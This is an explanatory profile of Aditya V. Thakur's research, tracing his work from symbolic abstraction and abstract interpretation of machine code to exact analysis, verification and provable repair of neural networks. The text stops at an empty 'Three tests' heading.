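# Aditya V. Thakur: from symbolic abstraction to the verification and repair of neural networks

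## Training in program analysis and the Wisconsin thesis, 2004–2014

Aditya V. Thakur is a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, who builds tools that prove facts about software. His 2014 doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin–Madison was on symbolic abstraction, a way of automating one of the harder parts of writing a program analyser. Since 2019 he has increasingly worked on neural networks, analysing them and changing their weights so that they provably meet a specification.

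### Background

A program analysis computes facts about what a program can do, such as whether an index can run past the end of an array or a divisor can be zero, without running the program on every input. No algorithm can answer such questions for every program, so an analyser that always finishes must sometimes fail to give an exact answer. Analysers meant for proofs over-approximate, which means they compute a set containing every state the program could reach and possibly some it could not. If the set contains no error states, the program cannot reach one, but an error state in the set may be a false alarm because the program may never reach it.

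Abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977, is the standard way to do this. The analyser computes with simplified descriptions that together cover everything the program could do. The set of descriptions it can use is called its abstract domain. With the domain of signs, a negative times a negative gives a positive, whatever the numbers. With the domain of intervals, if x lies in [2,10] before the statement x := x + 5, it lies in [7,15] afterwards.

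A deep neural network (DNN) is a function built from layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear function. This is often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a feed-forward network, numbers move only forward from layer to layer, so the network is equivalent to a program with arithmetic and if-statements but no loops. The mathematics of such programs involves polytopes, which are bounded regions with flat sides, such as line segments, polygons and boxes. It also involves linear programs (LPs), which are problems of minimising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. A computer can solve an LP in polynomial time.

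### Pune, Bangalore and Microsoft

Thakur received a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from the University of Pune in 2004. He then completed a master's at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore in 2008, supervised by R. Govindarajan, with a thesis titled "Comprehensive Path-sensitive Data-flow Analysis" (Thakur, 2023, *Curriculum Vitae*). Data-flow analysis carries facts along the paths through a program and merges them where paths meet. If x is 1 on one path and 2 on the other, an analysis that tracks constants can only record "unknown" after the merge, whereas a path-sensitive analysis keeps the two cases separate. Thakur's doctoral work returned to the question of how much information a merge loses and how much it can preserve.

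He spent the summer of 2005 as an intern at Microsoft Research in Redmond, and 2007–08 as an associate researcher at Microsoft Research India. In India he worked with Aditya Nori, Sriram Rajamani and Sai Deep Tetali on Yogi, a property checker that combines testing with static analysis. Yogi uses tests to search for a run that violates the property, while refining a coarse over-approximating model of the program until the model rules out such a run. Each method informs the other. For example, when testing fails to reach the error, the failure shows where the model needs more detail.

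### Wisconsin and machine code

In 2008 Thakur began his doctorate at Wisconsin under Thomas Reps, a specialist in program analysis. Some early papers, written with Ben Liblit and Shan Lu, were about isolating concurrency bugs. Most of the rest were about machine code, the instructions a processor executes. In his thesis, *Symbolic Abstraction*, Thakur (2014) explains that analysing machine code is useful because source code is unavailable for viruses and many commercial drivers, and because compilers can change a program's behaviour in ways that source-level tools miss. One of the thesis's tools, MCVETO, applies directed proof generation, the family of methods behind Yogi, to machine code. Thakur describes it as the first automatic verifier that could handle programs that rewrite their own instructions.

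Machine code also shows why abstract interpretation is laborious. The theory defines the best abstract version of each program step but gives no algorithm for finding it. So the designer must write an abstract version by hand for every kind of instruction and prove each one safe. Thakur thought the technique deserved its reputation as a "black art", a phrase he also used in the abstract for his 2014 talk *Through the Lens of Abstraction* at the High Confidence Software and Systems conference.

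One example in the thesis shows how a common shortcut, replacing each arithmetic operator in an instruction's definition with a safe abstract counterpart, can lose precision. The example uses a domain that can record linear equations between 32-bit registers, and an x86 instruction that adds the lowest byte of register eax to the second-lowest byte of ebx. If ebx equals ecx beforehand, the best description afterwards relates the lower two bytes of ebx to those of ecx and the lowest byte of eax. The shortcut yields only that ebx and ecx still agree in their lowest byte.

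In the other example, which involves no arithmetic, one instruction pushes 42 onto the stack and the next pops it into eax. The domain describes registers but not the stack, so an analyser that takes the instructions one at a time loses the 42 and ends up with no information about eax, while one that treats the pair as a single step gets eax = 42. Combining perfect abstract versions of single instructions therefore may not give a perfect abstract version of the sequence.

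### The definition

Symbolic abstraction means finding the most precise description in an abstract domain A that covers every solution of a logical formula φ. This description is usually written α̂(φ).

Finding the best abstract version of a program step reduces to computing α̂. Under the Cousots' definition, the "best" result comes from expanding a description a into the full set of states it stands for, running the step on each of them, and taking the tightest description that covers the results. Doing this directly is impractical because the expanded set may be infinite or too big to store. Expressing the description and the step as logical formulas avoids the expansion. For example, the description "x lies in [2,10]" becomes 2 ≤ x ≤ 10, and the step x := x + 5 becomes x′ = x + 5, where x′ is the value afterwards. Joining these formulas with "and" and applying α̂, with intervals for x′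 as the domain, gives [7,15]. The designer supplies a translation from descriptions to formulas, which is generally easy, and one general algorithm for α̂ computes the result.

The same operation lets different domains exchange information. If one analysis has established that a is even and another that a lies in [3,12], both facts can be written as one formula, and applying α̂ for intervals to that formula tightens the interval to [4,12]. Without α̂, someone has to write a conversion routine for every pair of domains.

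### Climbing from below

Reps, Mooly Sagiv and Greta Yorsh posed the problem in these terms in 2004 and gave a first general algorithm. The algorithm relies on an SMT solver, a program that takes a logical formula and either returns a solution (a "model") or reports that none exists.

For the integer formula x ≥ 1 and x² ≤ 10, with intervals as the domain, the algorithm starts from the empty description and requests any solution. If the solver returns 2, the description becomes [2,2]. The algorithm then requests a solution outside [2,2], and the solver returns 1, which extends the description to [1,2]. The next solution, 3, extends it to [1,3]. No solution lies outside [1,3], so that is the answer. Each query either widens the interval or confirms that it covers every solution. Three solutions are enough here, and on larger problems a handful can be enough even when the formula has millions.

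Suppose the solver runs out of time when the description is [1,2]. That interval omits the solution 3, so an analysis that used it could "prove" a faulty program correct. The algorithm can safely return only "no information", and the queries it has already made are wasted.

Andy King and Harald Søndergaard published a related method in 2010 for the domain of linear equations, and Matt Elder and colleagues extended it to machine arithmetic. It tests one equation at a time against the formula, rather than the whole current description. Thakur compared the two methods on eight Windows utilities. The one-equation method made 42% more solver calls on average but was still about ten times faster, because a solver handles the negation of one equation far more easily than the negation of a whole list. Both methods gave no useful result if they timed out.

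### Keeping both bounds

Thakur thought of the repair during a talk by King at a Dagstuhl seminar. When the solver finds no solution that violates an equation, that equation holds for all solutions. The existing algorithm then moved on to the next row. The repaired algorithm also keeps the equation, so the equations collected so far are a safe answer at any point. *Bilateral Algorithms for Symbolic Abstraction* (Thakur, Elder and Reps, 2012) generalised this method from linear equations to a framework for many domains.

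The bilateral algorithm keeps a lower and an upper description of the solutions. In each round it picks a test description that covers the lower one but not all of the upper one. If the solver finds a solution outside the test description, the lower description expands to include it. If none exists, the upper description shrinks to its overlap with the test description. For intervals, a single end of the lower interval can serve as the test description, and the algorithm then runs on the formula above as follows.

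| Request to the solver: a solution with | Result | Lower description | Upper description |
|---|---|---|---|
| no further condition | 2 | [2,2] | no information |
| x < 2 | 1 | [1,2] | no information |
| x < 1 | none | [1,2] | x ≥ 1 |
| x > 2 | 3 | [1,3] | x ≥ 1 |
| x > 3 | none | [1,3] | [1,3] |

If this run is interrupted after the third or fourth query, the algorithm returns x ≥ 1, which is true of every solution and may well be enough to prove what the analyst wanted. If it is interrupted after the second, it does no better than the older method. If the solver never times out and the domain contains no endless sequence of ever larger or ever smaller descriptions, the two bounds meet at exactly α̂(φ).

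On the same eight utilities, Thakur found that the bilateral version, with its upper bound, was about 10% slower than the one-equation method and strictly more precise at an average of 3.1% of the program points he compared. One program gained precision at 15% of its points, while four gained none, including one on which the older method had timed out 16 times. On these figures, resilience to timeouts adds little running time, but most of the programs barely needed it.

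### Descending from above

The other 2012 method uses no examples and reasons downwards from "no information". It grew out of Stålmarck's method, an old decision procedure for propositional logic. Given a formula made of true-or-false variables, Stålmarck's method tries to prove that the formula is always true by assuming that it can be false and deriving a contradiction. It applies simple rules of deduction until they yield nothing new. Then it uses the Dilemma Rule, which takes an open question, applies the simple rules under each of the two possible answers, and keeps the conclusions that both produce. Since one of the answers must be right, the shared conclusions must hold. Patents covered the method for years, and Thakur thinks this may have discouraged researchers from experimenting with it.

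He and Reps noticed that every part of Stålmarck's method corresponds to a concept in abstract interpretation. The facts derived so far form a description in an abstract domain, and the rules of deduction tighten that description. Keeping what two branches have in common is the merge that an ordinary program analysis performs where two paths meet. Stålmarck's original method is then one instance of a general algorithm, with a domain that records which variables must be equal or opposite. With a richer domain, the same algorithm reasons about arithmetic.

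The correspondence is useful in both directions. The generalised method computes an over-approximation of α̂ when given a formula that describes a program step, and it tightens this from above, so stopping early always leaves a safe answer. It also works as a decision procedure for arbitrary formulas, because a formula has no solution if the description shrinks to nothing. Thakur called solvers designed this way "Satisfiability Modulo Abstraction".

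In *A Method for Symbolic Computation of Abstract Operations*, Thakur and Reps (2012) tested the first use against the one-equation method on the Windows utilities, which ranged from 532 to 4,751 instructions. With a limit of one second per block of code, the new method was 11.3 times faster. The facts it derived about the registers were as precise as the older method's at 76.9% of the program points compared, more precise at 19.8% and less precise at 3.3%. The new method could be both faster and more precise because the older one, though exact when it finishes, often did not finish and then returned no information.

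The result is good but limited in scope. The programs are small, and the analyses leave out library code, modelling library calls in a way that Thakur and Reps concede is generally unsound. The comparison between the two methods is still fair, since both ran under the same conditions, but the derived facts are not proofs about the complete programs. The method can also miss facts by design. Suppose x is a two-bit number and the formula says that x is not 0, not 1 and not 2. Then x must be 3, but the method takes in one condition at a time, and the domain of linear equations cannot express a condition such as "x is not 0", so the method derives nothing from any of them. In the thesis's later comparison with the bilateral algorithm, on ten utilities, the descending method was 2.7 times faster when both had one second per call. Compared with a bilateral algorithm given unlimited time, it was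 more precise at some points in eight programs and less precise at some points in three, with two programs in both groups.

For the second use, Thakur and Reps chose a family of formulas shaped like a chain of diamonds. Each diamond starts at a number a₀ and ends at a number a₁, with two routes between them, one through b and one through c. Both b and c are larger than a₀, and at least one of them is smaller than a₁, so a₀ < a₁. If many diamonds are linked and the last number is required to be smaller than the first, the formula has no solution. A solver that tries every combination of left and right routes must check twice as many cases with each added diamond. The Dilemma Rule splits on one diamond, derives a₀ < a₁ on both sides, keeps that result, and goes on to the next diamond. Version 3.2 of Z3, Microsoft's widely used solver, needed more than 1,000 seconds for 23 diamonds, while the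 generalised Stålmarck method took 0.78 seconds for 25.

These formulas suit the Dilemma Rule perfectly, and Thakur and Reps did not claim to have beaten mature solvers in general. In his thesis, Thakur wrote that he spent a long time trying to build a competitive solver based purely on Stålmarck's method. He gave up because mainstream solvers had improved too much and, in his experience, the merging operations required too much computation beyond about 50 variables.

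### Whole programs, and the end of the doctorate

To prove a property of a loop, an analyser needs an inductive invariant, a fact that holds on entry and that each pass through the loop preserves. Thakur shows that if the analyser uses the best abstract version of every step, the usual iteration over the loop finds the best inductive invariant the domain can express, provided the iteration terminates and the solver never times out. Santini, a tool based on this principle, needed only 1,200 lines of code for its abstract domain. Thakur tried it on 19 cases that Microsoft's checker Corral had left undecided even with help from Houdini, an established invariant generator, and nine got a definite answer. Because the cases were selected from Houdini's failures, the result shows what Santini can add to Houdini, not which is better overall.

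In 2013 Thakur received a Google PhD Fellowship in Programming Technology and a place as a young researcher at the first Heidelberg Laureate Forum. He also shared his department's Outstanding Graduate Student Research Award for 2013–14. His fellowship mentor, Nick Kidd, helped him build DiSSolve, a solver that spreads a propositional problem over many machines. It combines Stålmarck's merging with the techniques of mainstream solvers. Thakur defended his thesis on 8 August 2014 before a committee that included Sagiv.

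The thesis compares symbolic abstraction with machine learning. The 2004 algorithm resembles Find-S, a textbook procedure that starts from the narrowest possible hypothesis and widens it for each positive example it fails to cover. Find-S can use only the examples it is given, whereas symbolic abstraction starts from a formula that fully defines the concept and can use a solver to produce the next useful example. Its result must also cover every true case if it is to support a proof, while a learned concept may miss some. Thakur thought a probabilistic guarantee could sometimes be enough, for instance in a tool that only looks for bugs.

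## The first Davis years and the turn to neural networks, 2014–2020

After his doctorate, Thakur spent a year as a research engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, working with Phitchaya Mangpo Phothilimthana and Rastislav Bodík on superoptimization, the search for the most efficient sequence of instructions that does the same job as a given one. He was a software engineer at Google from 2015 to 2017, then became an assistant professor at UC Davis in 2017. In his first years there, he worked mainly on making abstract interpreters faster.

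### Fixpoints in parallel

An abstract interpreter sets up one equation for each point in a program, merging the descriptions that arrive from the points just before that one. If the program has no loops, the interpreter can solve each equation once, in order. In a loop, the description at the top depends on the one at the bottom and vice versa, so the interpreter starts from empty descriptions and applies the equations repeatedly until it reaches a fixpoint, where nothing changes.

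Suppose a loop starts with x = 0 and adds 1 on every pass. The interval for x at the top of the loop grows from [0,0] to [0,1] to [0,2] and would keep growing forever. Interpreters therefore use widening, which moves any end of the interval that has changed straight to infinity, here giving [0,∞). This deliberate overshoot is safe, but it makes the precision of the result depend on the order of the steps. *Deterministic Parallel Fixpoint Computation* (Kim, Venet and Thakur, 2019) gives an example with two loops in which one order yields [0,∞) for x at the end of the program. Another order, which enters the later loop before the earlier one has settled, yields no information about x.

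This makes it hard to share the work among processor cores. If each core applies whichever equation is ready, the order depends on timing, and analyzing the same program twice can give different results. Most interpreters avoid the problem with an algorithm that François Bourdoncle published in 1993. It puts all the program points into one sequence, with brackets around the loops, and finishes each loop before moving on. The result is always the same, but the analysis can use only one core at a time.

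Thakur, his doctoral student Sung Kook Kim and Arnaud Venet of Facebook replaced the sequence with a "weak partial order", which records only which points must wait for which others, so cores can work on independent branches at the same time. To keep the outcome fixed, nothing outside a loop may read a value from inside it until the loop has settled. They proved that every run reaches the same fixpoint as Bourdoncle's method. Their algorithm builds the order in almost linear time, while Bourdoncle's takes cubic time in the worst case.

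They built this into IKOS, NASA's open-source analyser for C and C++, and timed it on 1,017 C programs that each took the original IKOS at least five seconds to analyse. With four cores, the average speed-up was 2.06 times and the highest was 3.63. Eight threads raised the average only to 2.46, because the gain depends on the program's structure. Analysis ran 10.97 times faster on 16 cores for an audit-log summary tool with a loop that branches to many separate handlers, while programs with one dominant path gained little. Programs that took longer to analyse tended to gain more, and the slowest quarter averaged a speed-up of 2.38 times on four cores.

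The Davis Automated Reasoning Group, which Thakur leads, reports that IKOS and Facebook's SPARTA have integrated the algorithm. Venet worked at Facebook and had co-written the 2014 paper on IKOS, so both tools were connected to the work through him. The group also reports that Frama-C/Eva, another static analyser, now uses weak partial orders in its core instead of Bourdoncle's orders, and that its new debugger relies on them.

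A second paper reduced the memory that interpreters need. Interpreters usually keep the description for every program point until the end, then check the programmer's assertions. In *Memory-Efficient Fixpoint Computation*, Kim, Venet and Thakur (2020) worked out the earliest moment at which an interpreter can check each assertion and discard each description. Loops complicate this because a later pass may need a description that looks finished. The analysis still follows Bourdoncle's order and gives the same results, and they proved that no other scheme can use less memory with that order. Peak memory fell to an average of 4.07% of what IKOS needed across 784 verification benchmarks, and to 43.7% across 426 open-source programs checked for buffer overflows. In one case it fell from 46 gigabytes to 56 megabytes. The paper won the Radhia Cousot Young Researcher Best Paper Award at the 2020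 Static Analysis Symposium.

In August 2020 Joey Dodds and Shpat Morina interviewed Thakur for *Building Better Systems*, a podcast by the company Galois. They discussed the analysis tools he had wished for in industry and how to expose a research group to industry. The episode came out in April 2021, and its title quotes him on what makes such tools usable: "If it goes too slow, they'll turn it off". Both fixpoint papers fit that view, since the original IKOS would have found the same facts if developers could give it unlimited time and memory.

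### Learned descriptions of code

Thakur and his Davis colleague Cindy Rubio-González jointly supervised Daniel DeFreez, who looked for mistakes in how programs handle errors. A C function usually signals failure through its return value, but the language doesn't define which values mean failure. An analyser has to infer this before it can find code that ignores a failure. In 2018 the three represented functions as embeddings, which are lists of numbers, learned from paths through the program so that functions with similar roles get similar numbers. A 2019 paper described how to infer error specifications, which state the values a function returns on failure, by expanding a small amount of domain knowledge.

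The Davis Automated Reasoning Group credits these tools with finding more than 200 bugs in projects including the Linux kernel and OpenSSL. Similarity between embeddings proves nothing, but Thakur had already suggested in his thesis that a tool that only looks for bugs doesn't need proof.

### From programs to networks

Thakur turned to neural networks in 2019, working with Matthew Sotoudeh, then an undergraduate at Davis. Their first joint paper on the subject appeared that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Sotoudeh came second in the student research competition at POPL 2020, a leading conference on programming languages. He later received a graduate fellowship from the National Science Foundation and an honourable mention in the Computing Research Association's 2021 award for undergraduate researchers.

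The papers from this period say neural networks are worth studying because people were starting to use them in safety-critical systems such as aircraft control, but they don't explain why Thakur himself changed subject. His grants show that the change was gradual. Facebook gave him research awards for concurrent abstract interpretation in 2018, code embeddings in 2019, and patching neural networks in 2020.

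The step from programs to neural networks was technically short. The networks have no loops, so there is no fixpoint to find, and the difficulty is the branching. Each ReLU has two possible outcomes, so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of outcomes. The inputs that produce a given combination form a linear region, within which the network is a single linear function.

Existing tools either tried to analyze all these regions exactly, which can take exponential time, or over-approximated them and lost precision. Sotoudeh and Thakur also analyzed the network exactly, but only along one straight line through its input space.

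### Splitting a line exactly

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) uses a toy network for loan applications. From an applicant's age a and income b, in thousands of dollars, the network computes −1.7a + b + 3 and 2a − 1.3b + 3, then applies a ReLU to each to get an approval score and an extra premium. An applicant who earns $30,000 at age 20 expects their income to rise steadily to $50,000 at 30.

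Along that line, the first sum rises from −1 to 2, so it crosses zero a third of the way, at age 23⅓. The second falls from 4 to −2 and crosses zero two thirds of the way, at age 26⅔. These are the only places where a ReLU switches, so they divide the line into three pieces, and the network is linear on each. Its outputs at the ends of a piece therefore determine its outputs in between. The score is 0 until age 23⅓ and then rises steadily to 2, while the premium falls steadily from 4, reaches 0 at age 26⅔ and stays there.

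For a deeper network, the algorithm repeats this step at each layer. Each piece is still a straight segment when it reaches the next layer, because all the earlier layers are linear on it. Suppose a further layer computed ReLU(score − premium). On the middle piece, the difference runs from −2 to 1 and crosses zero two thirds of the way along, so the algorithm adds a break at the corresponding point on the original line, at about age 25.6. The difference keeps the same sign throughout each of the other two pieces, so the algorithm does not split them.

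For a fixed number of layers, the number of pieces grows at most polynomially with layer width. In practice, most ReLUs do not switch along a given line, and the algorithm often finished within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tried it on a network for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The network takes the position and motion of an approaching plane and outputs one of five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or "weak left". On one line, representing a head-on approach from varying distances, they found a stretch of "strong left" inside an otherwise "weak left" zone. A plot made from sampled points did not show it. By overlaying many such lines, they also found an area behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left could trigger a weak left turn, towards the intruder. Denser sampling might have found both, but there is no way to know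 in advance how dense the samples must be.

### Integrated Gradients

The same algorithm settled a question about Integrated Gradients, a method from Google that estimates how much each input, such as a pixel, contributed to a network's output. It starts from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. For each input i it averages the gradient (how fast the output F changes as that input changes) along the way, then multiplies by the total change in that input:

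IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Before 2019 nobody knew how to compute this integral exactly for a complex network, so users sampled the gradient at evenly spaced points. The function ReLU(x − 1), with baseline 0 and input 2, shows what can go wrong. Its gradient is 0 up to x = 1 and 1 from there on, so the exact attribution is 1, which is also the total change in the output. Three steps of sampling give these results:

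| Method | Points where it takes the gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand sum | 0, 0.67, 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Right-hand sum | 0.67, 1.33, 2 | 1.33 |
| Trapezoidal rule | all four, with the two ends at half weight | 1 |
| Exact method | one point in each linear piece | 1 |

The trapezoidal rule is correct here only because the break falls exactly halfway. For ReLU(x − 0.9), the exact attribution is 1.1, but every sampled gradient is the same as before, so the three sums do not change. The exact method gives 1.1 because it first finds the linear pieces, and the gradient is constant within each.

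Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the left-hand sum, the usual choice at the time, with exact values on three image classifiers. They took as many samples as the method's inventors recommended, enough for the attributions to add up to roughly the total change in the output. The average error was still between 24% and 45%. The recommended check covers only the total, so errors on individual pixels can cancel out.

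They then counted how many samples each rule needed to come reliably within 5% of the exact answer. The left-hand sum needed an average of 137 on the smallest network and 269 on the largest, while the trapezoidal rule needed 92 and 223. These averages exclude images that needed more than 1,000 samples, and on every network the trapezoidal rule did worse for some images. The exact method needed far more gradients, about 2,600 on the smallest network and 14,000 on the largest. For large networks, it is therefore most useful as a benchmark for choosing a rule that needs less computation.

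The Davis Automated Reasoning Group states on its research page that Google uses the group's "improved method" for Integrated Gradients. In *SyReNN*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) write that the official code switched to trapezoidal sampling because of their findings. Google therefore appears to have adopted a better, centuries-old sampling rule rather than the new algorithm, which supplied the evidence for the change.

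### A test of the linear explanation

An adversarial example is an input with a change too small for a person to notice that makes a network misclassify it. In a well-known paper, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed that such inputs exist because networks are too linear. On this account, an image and its adversarial version lie in a region where the network behaves like one linear function.

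Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the linear pieces along the line from each original image to its adversarial version, and found many. In one set of normally trained classifiers, the line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces as a line of the same length in a random direction, although for a quarter of the images the ratio was 0.99 or less. Neighbouring pieces could have nearly the same slope, so the count alone does not refute the explanation. They therefore also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average difference of more than 250%, which is much stronger evidence against the explanation. The attack that Goodfellow and his colleagues derived from it still works, but their account of why it works needs replacing.

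They also noticed that networks trained to resist such attacks had up to five times fewer pieces along the same lines. They left open whether having fewer pieces makes a network more robust or whether robust training happens to produce fewer pieces.

### From lines to polygons

In an August 2019 preprint, *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, Sotoudeh and Thakur extended the method to two-dimensional regions and described its uses in terms from program verification. A "weakest precondition" is the set of all inputs that lead to a given kind of output, and a "strongest postcondition" is the set of all outputs that a given set of inputs can produce. They checked three network controllers, including one that balances a pendulum, by computing postconditions one time step after another. They verified significantly more steps than Reluplex, a leading solver for networks, did in the same time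 limit, and they found a safety violation in one controller. The preprint also covered patching a network's mistakes, the subject of a 2019 workshop paper that was a forerunner of Thakur's work on provable repair.

The published tool, SyReNN, stores a polygon as a list of its corners in order. If a ReLU switches inside the polygon, it switches along a straight line. The tool finds the two edges that this line crosses, adds a corner on each, and divides the polygon in two. After it has done this for every layer, the network is linear on each of the resulting polygons.

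This makes some proofs about infinitely many inputs quite easy. On a polygon where the network is linear, the output at any point is a weighted average of the outputs at the corners. If the corner outputs all lie in a convex target region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), so does every other output from the polygon, and only the corners need to be checked.

Sotoudeh and Thakur used SyReNN to draw maps of the ACAS Xu advisories and compared it with DeepPoly, an analyser that over-approximates a network's outputs. SyReNN took 10 to 13 seconds per map and divided each into 31,000 to 39,000 polygons. DeepPoly took 8 to 10 seconds with a 25-by-25 grid but left most of the interesting area undecided, and it was still imprecise with a 100-by-100 grid, which took 128 to 153 seconds. The comparison favours SyReNN because DeepPoly's designers built it to rule out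 adversarial examples, usually in regions with far more than two dimensions.

Each map also fixes three of the network's five inputs (the intruder's heading and the speeds of both planes), so a map with no errors doesn't rule out errors at other headings and speeds. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried higher-dimensional regions and found that tracking all the faces took too much computation. SyReNN also rounds its numbers, so the corners it computes can be slightly out of place, and a strict proof would need exact arithmetic.

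### Abstract domains for weights

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020), in *Abstract Neural Networks*, took the opposite approach and shrank the network while keeping all the inputs. They merge groups of nodes and replace the exact weights with a description from an abstract domain, such as an interval for each weight. The smaller network stands for every ordinary network whose weights fit the description. If, for each input, at least one of these networks gives the same output as the original, anything an analyst proves about all of them is also true of the original. Pavithra Prabhakar and a colleague had already done this for intervals and ReLUs, and Sotoudeh and Thakur wanted to know when it works in general.

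Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden nodes, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). It has three outputs: the sum of the hidden nodes, the first node alone and the second alone. For x = 1 these are 1, 1 and 0. Merging the hidden nodes gives one node whose incoming weight can be anything in [−1,1]. Its outgoing weights are doubled because it replaces two nodes, so they are 2 for the first output and anything in [0,2] for the other two. An incoming weight of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 2, 2 and 0 reproduce the original outputs for x = 1.

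The example fails with Leaky ReLU, a common variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of turning them into zero. If it halves them, the original network's outputs for x = 1 are 0.5, 1 and −0.5. The merged node has a single value, and no outgoing weight is negative, so the second and third outputs can never have opposite signs. The small network therefore no longer covers the original, and a property proved for the small one might not hold for the original.

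Sotoudeh and Thakur proved that the construction is safe if the non-linear function never gives negative values and meets a weak form of continuity. This condition requires that, for any set of inputs, the function equals the average of its values on the set at some point between the smallest and largest inputs. For functions that can give negative values, such as Leaky ReLU, they gave a remedy that works on a bounded set of inputs. It shifts the hidden values up until none is negative and corrects for the shift in the next layer, adding at most one node per layer.

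The paper contains no experiments, so it does not show how far a real network can shrink before its description becomes too vague to prove anything. Computing the description can also be difficult, because there are infinitely many ways to average the weights of merged nodes. A finite number of cases is enough for convex domains such as intervals, and for other domains Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest using iterative techniques from symbolic abstraction, the subject of Thakur's thesis.

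## Provable repair of neural networks, 2021–2023

From 2019, Sotoudeh and Thakur also worked on removing the faults they found in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network. Their first method, described in *Correcting Deep Neural Networks with Small, Generalizing Patches* (2019), changed one weight at a time, always choosing the change that satisfied the most constraints. It usually left part of the fault in place. They tried to remove misplaced pockets of "strong left" and "strong right" and the band of "weak left" behind the aircraft, and to make the boundary between the two strong turns symmetrical. Changing five of about 13,000 weights raised the share of constraints met from 99.6% to 99.994% for the pockets, from 99.6% to 99.98% for the band, and from 88.5% to 97.0% for the symmetry. The patches also helped on an untargeted map for higher speeds, but there the symmetry patch created a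 small new area of "strong right" where the advice should have been "weak left".

### The provable repair problem

In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) set the stricter task of constructing, from a network N, a network N′ that provably satisfies an entire specification. The specification gives a set of inputs and the linear inequalities that the output for each input must satisfy, for example that the score for "fox squirrel" exceeds every other score. The set is finite in point repair, whereas in polytope repair it consists of polytopes that each contain infinitely many inputs.

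Retraining and fine-tuning, the usual remedies, cannot guarantee this. Retraining adds the faulty inputs to the original training data and starts again, which can take days or weeks and is impossible if the data are private or lost. Fine-tuning continues training on the faulty inputs alone. Both use gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on a finite set of examples. It may stop before the network handles every example correctly, and it guarantees nothing about the points of a polytope that lie between the examples. If it fails, the user doesn't know whether a repair is impossible or a different step size would have worked.

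Thakur's group also evaluates repairs by their drawdown and generalization, since a lookup table of corrected answers could satisfy any specification that is a finite list of inputs. Drawdown is the accuracy the network loses on inputs unlike the repaired ones, and generalization is the accuracy it gains on similar inputs outside the specification. No theorem in this work bounds either, so the group has to measure both on test sets.

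### Why one layer is already hard

The 2021 paper explains the difficulty with a small network that, for positive inputs, computes

N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

Its output is −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The specification requires the first output to lie in [−1, −0.8] and the second in [−0.2, 0].

Doubling the weight in the second neuron, to give ReLU(2x − 1), makes its output rise twice as fast, but also moves the point where it becomes active from x = 1 to x = 0.5. The weight therefore controls both the values and the borders of the linear regions. As the weight changes, the output at a fixed input changes linearly only until some neuron switches on or off. Each of the many possible combinations of active and inactive neurons is a separate linear problem.

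Repairing even one layer of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The exception is a final layer with no ReLU after it, which can be repaired by solving a linear program. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues used a network verifier to search for the smallest repair (*Minimal modifications of deep neural networks using verification*, 2020). According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, that method could repair only three points on an ACAS Xu network, even after running for a few days.

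### Two copies of the weights

Sotoudeh and Thakur's solution, a decoupled network, makes every layer as easy to repair as a linear final layer. It holds two copies of the weights. The activation copy runs like the original network and determines which neurons are active. The value copy computes the output. Each neuron in the value copy outputs the number it computes, even a negative one, if its counterpart in the activation copy is active, and zero otherwise. While the copies are identical, the decoupled network computes exactly what the original did.

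A repair changes only the value copy, so no neuron ever switches. The output for an input x is then exactly linear in the weights of any one value layer:

N′(x) = N(x) + JₓΔ

Here Δ is the list of weight changes, and Jₓ contains the rate at which the output changes with each weight. Substituting this into the specification gives linear inequalities in Δ.

In the example, Δ₂ is the change to the weight in the first neuron, Δ₃ the change to the weight in the second, and Δ₄ the change to the second neuron's constant. (Δ₁ belongs to a neuron that is active only for negative inputs.) The two outputs become

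N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

The first output must fall to −0.8 or below, so Δ₂ must be at least 0.6. With Δ₂ = 0.6, the second output drops to −1.9, and the other two changes must raise it by at least 1.7. Using Δ₃ requires a smaller change than using Δ₄ because the input multiplies Δ₃ by 1.5. The repair with the smallest total change is therefore Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ ≈ 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

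The same weights would fail in an ordinary network. The second neuron would become active at about x = 0.47, and the output at 0.5 would be −0.73, outside the permitted range.

The solver minimises either the sum of the weight changes or the largest of them, in the hope that a small change causes little drawdown. If the linear program has no solution, no change to this value layer can satisfy the specification. Point repair also works with smooth activation functions such as tanh. The value copy replaces each function with its tangent at the point the activation copy computed.

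### From points to polytopes

Changing the value copy does not move the linear regions, so checking only the corners of each region, as SyReNN does, still works after a repair. The polytope algorithm therefore uses SyReNN's method to divide each polytope into linear regions, then runs point repair on their corners, called "key points".

Suppose the small network's output must lie in [−0.8, −0.4] for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. Two linear regions meet at x = 1, so the key points are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The algorithm checks x = 1 twice, once for each region, because the repaired network's output may jump there. Setting Δ₂ to −0.2 changes only one weight and repairs the network for every x in the interval, with outputs of −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7 at the three points. Reducing the interval to key points requires a piecewise-linear network, so the method excludes tanh activations.

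### Three tests

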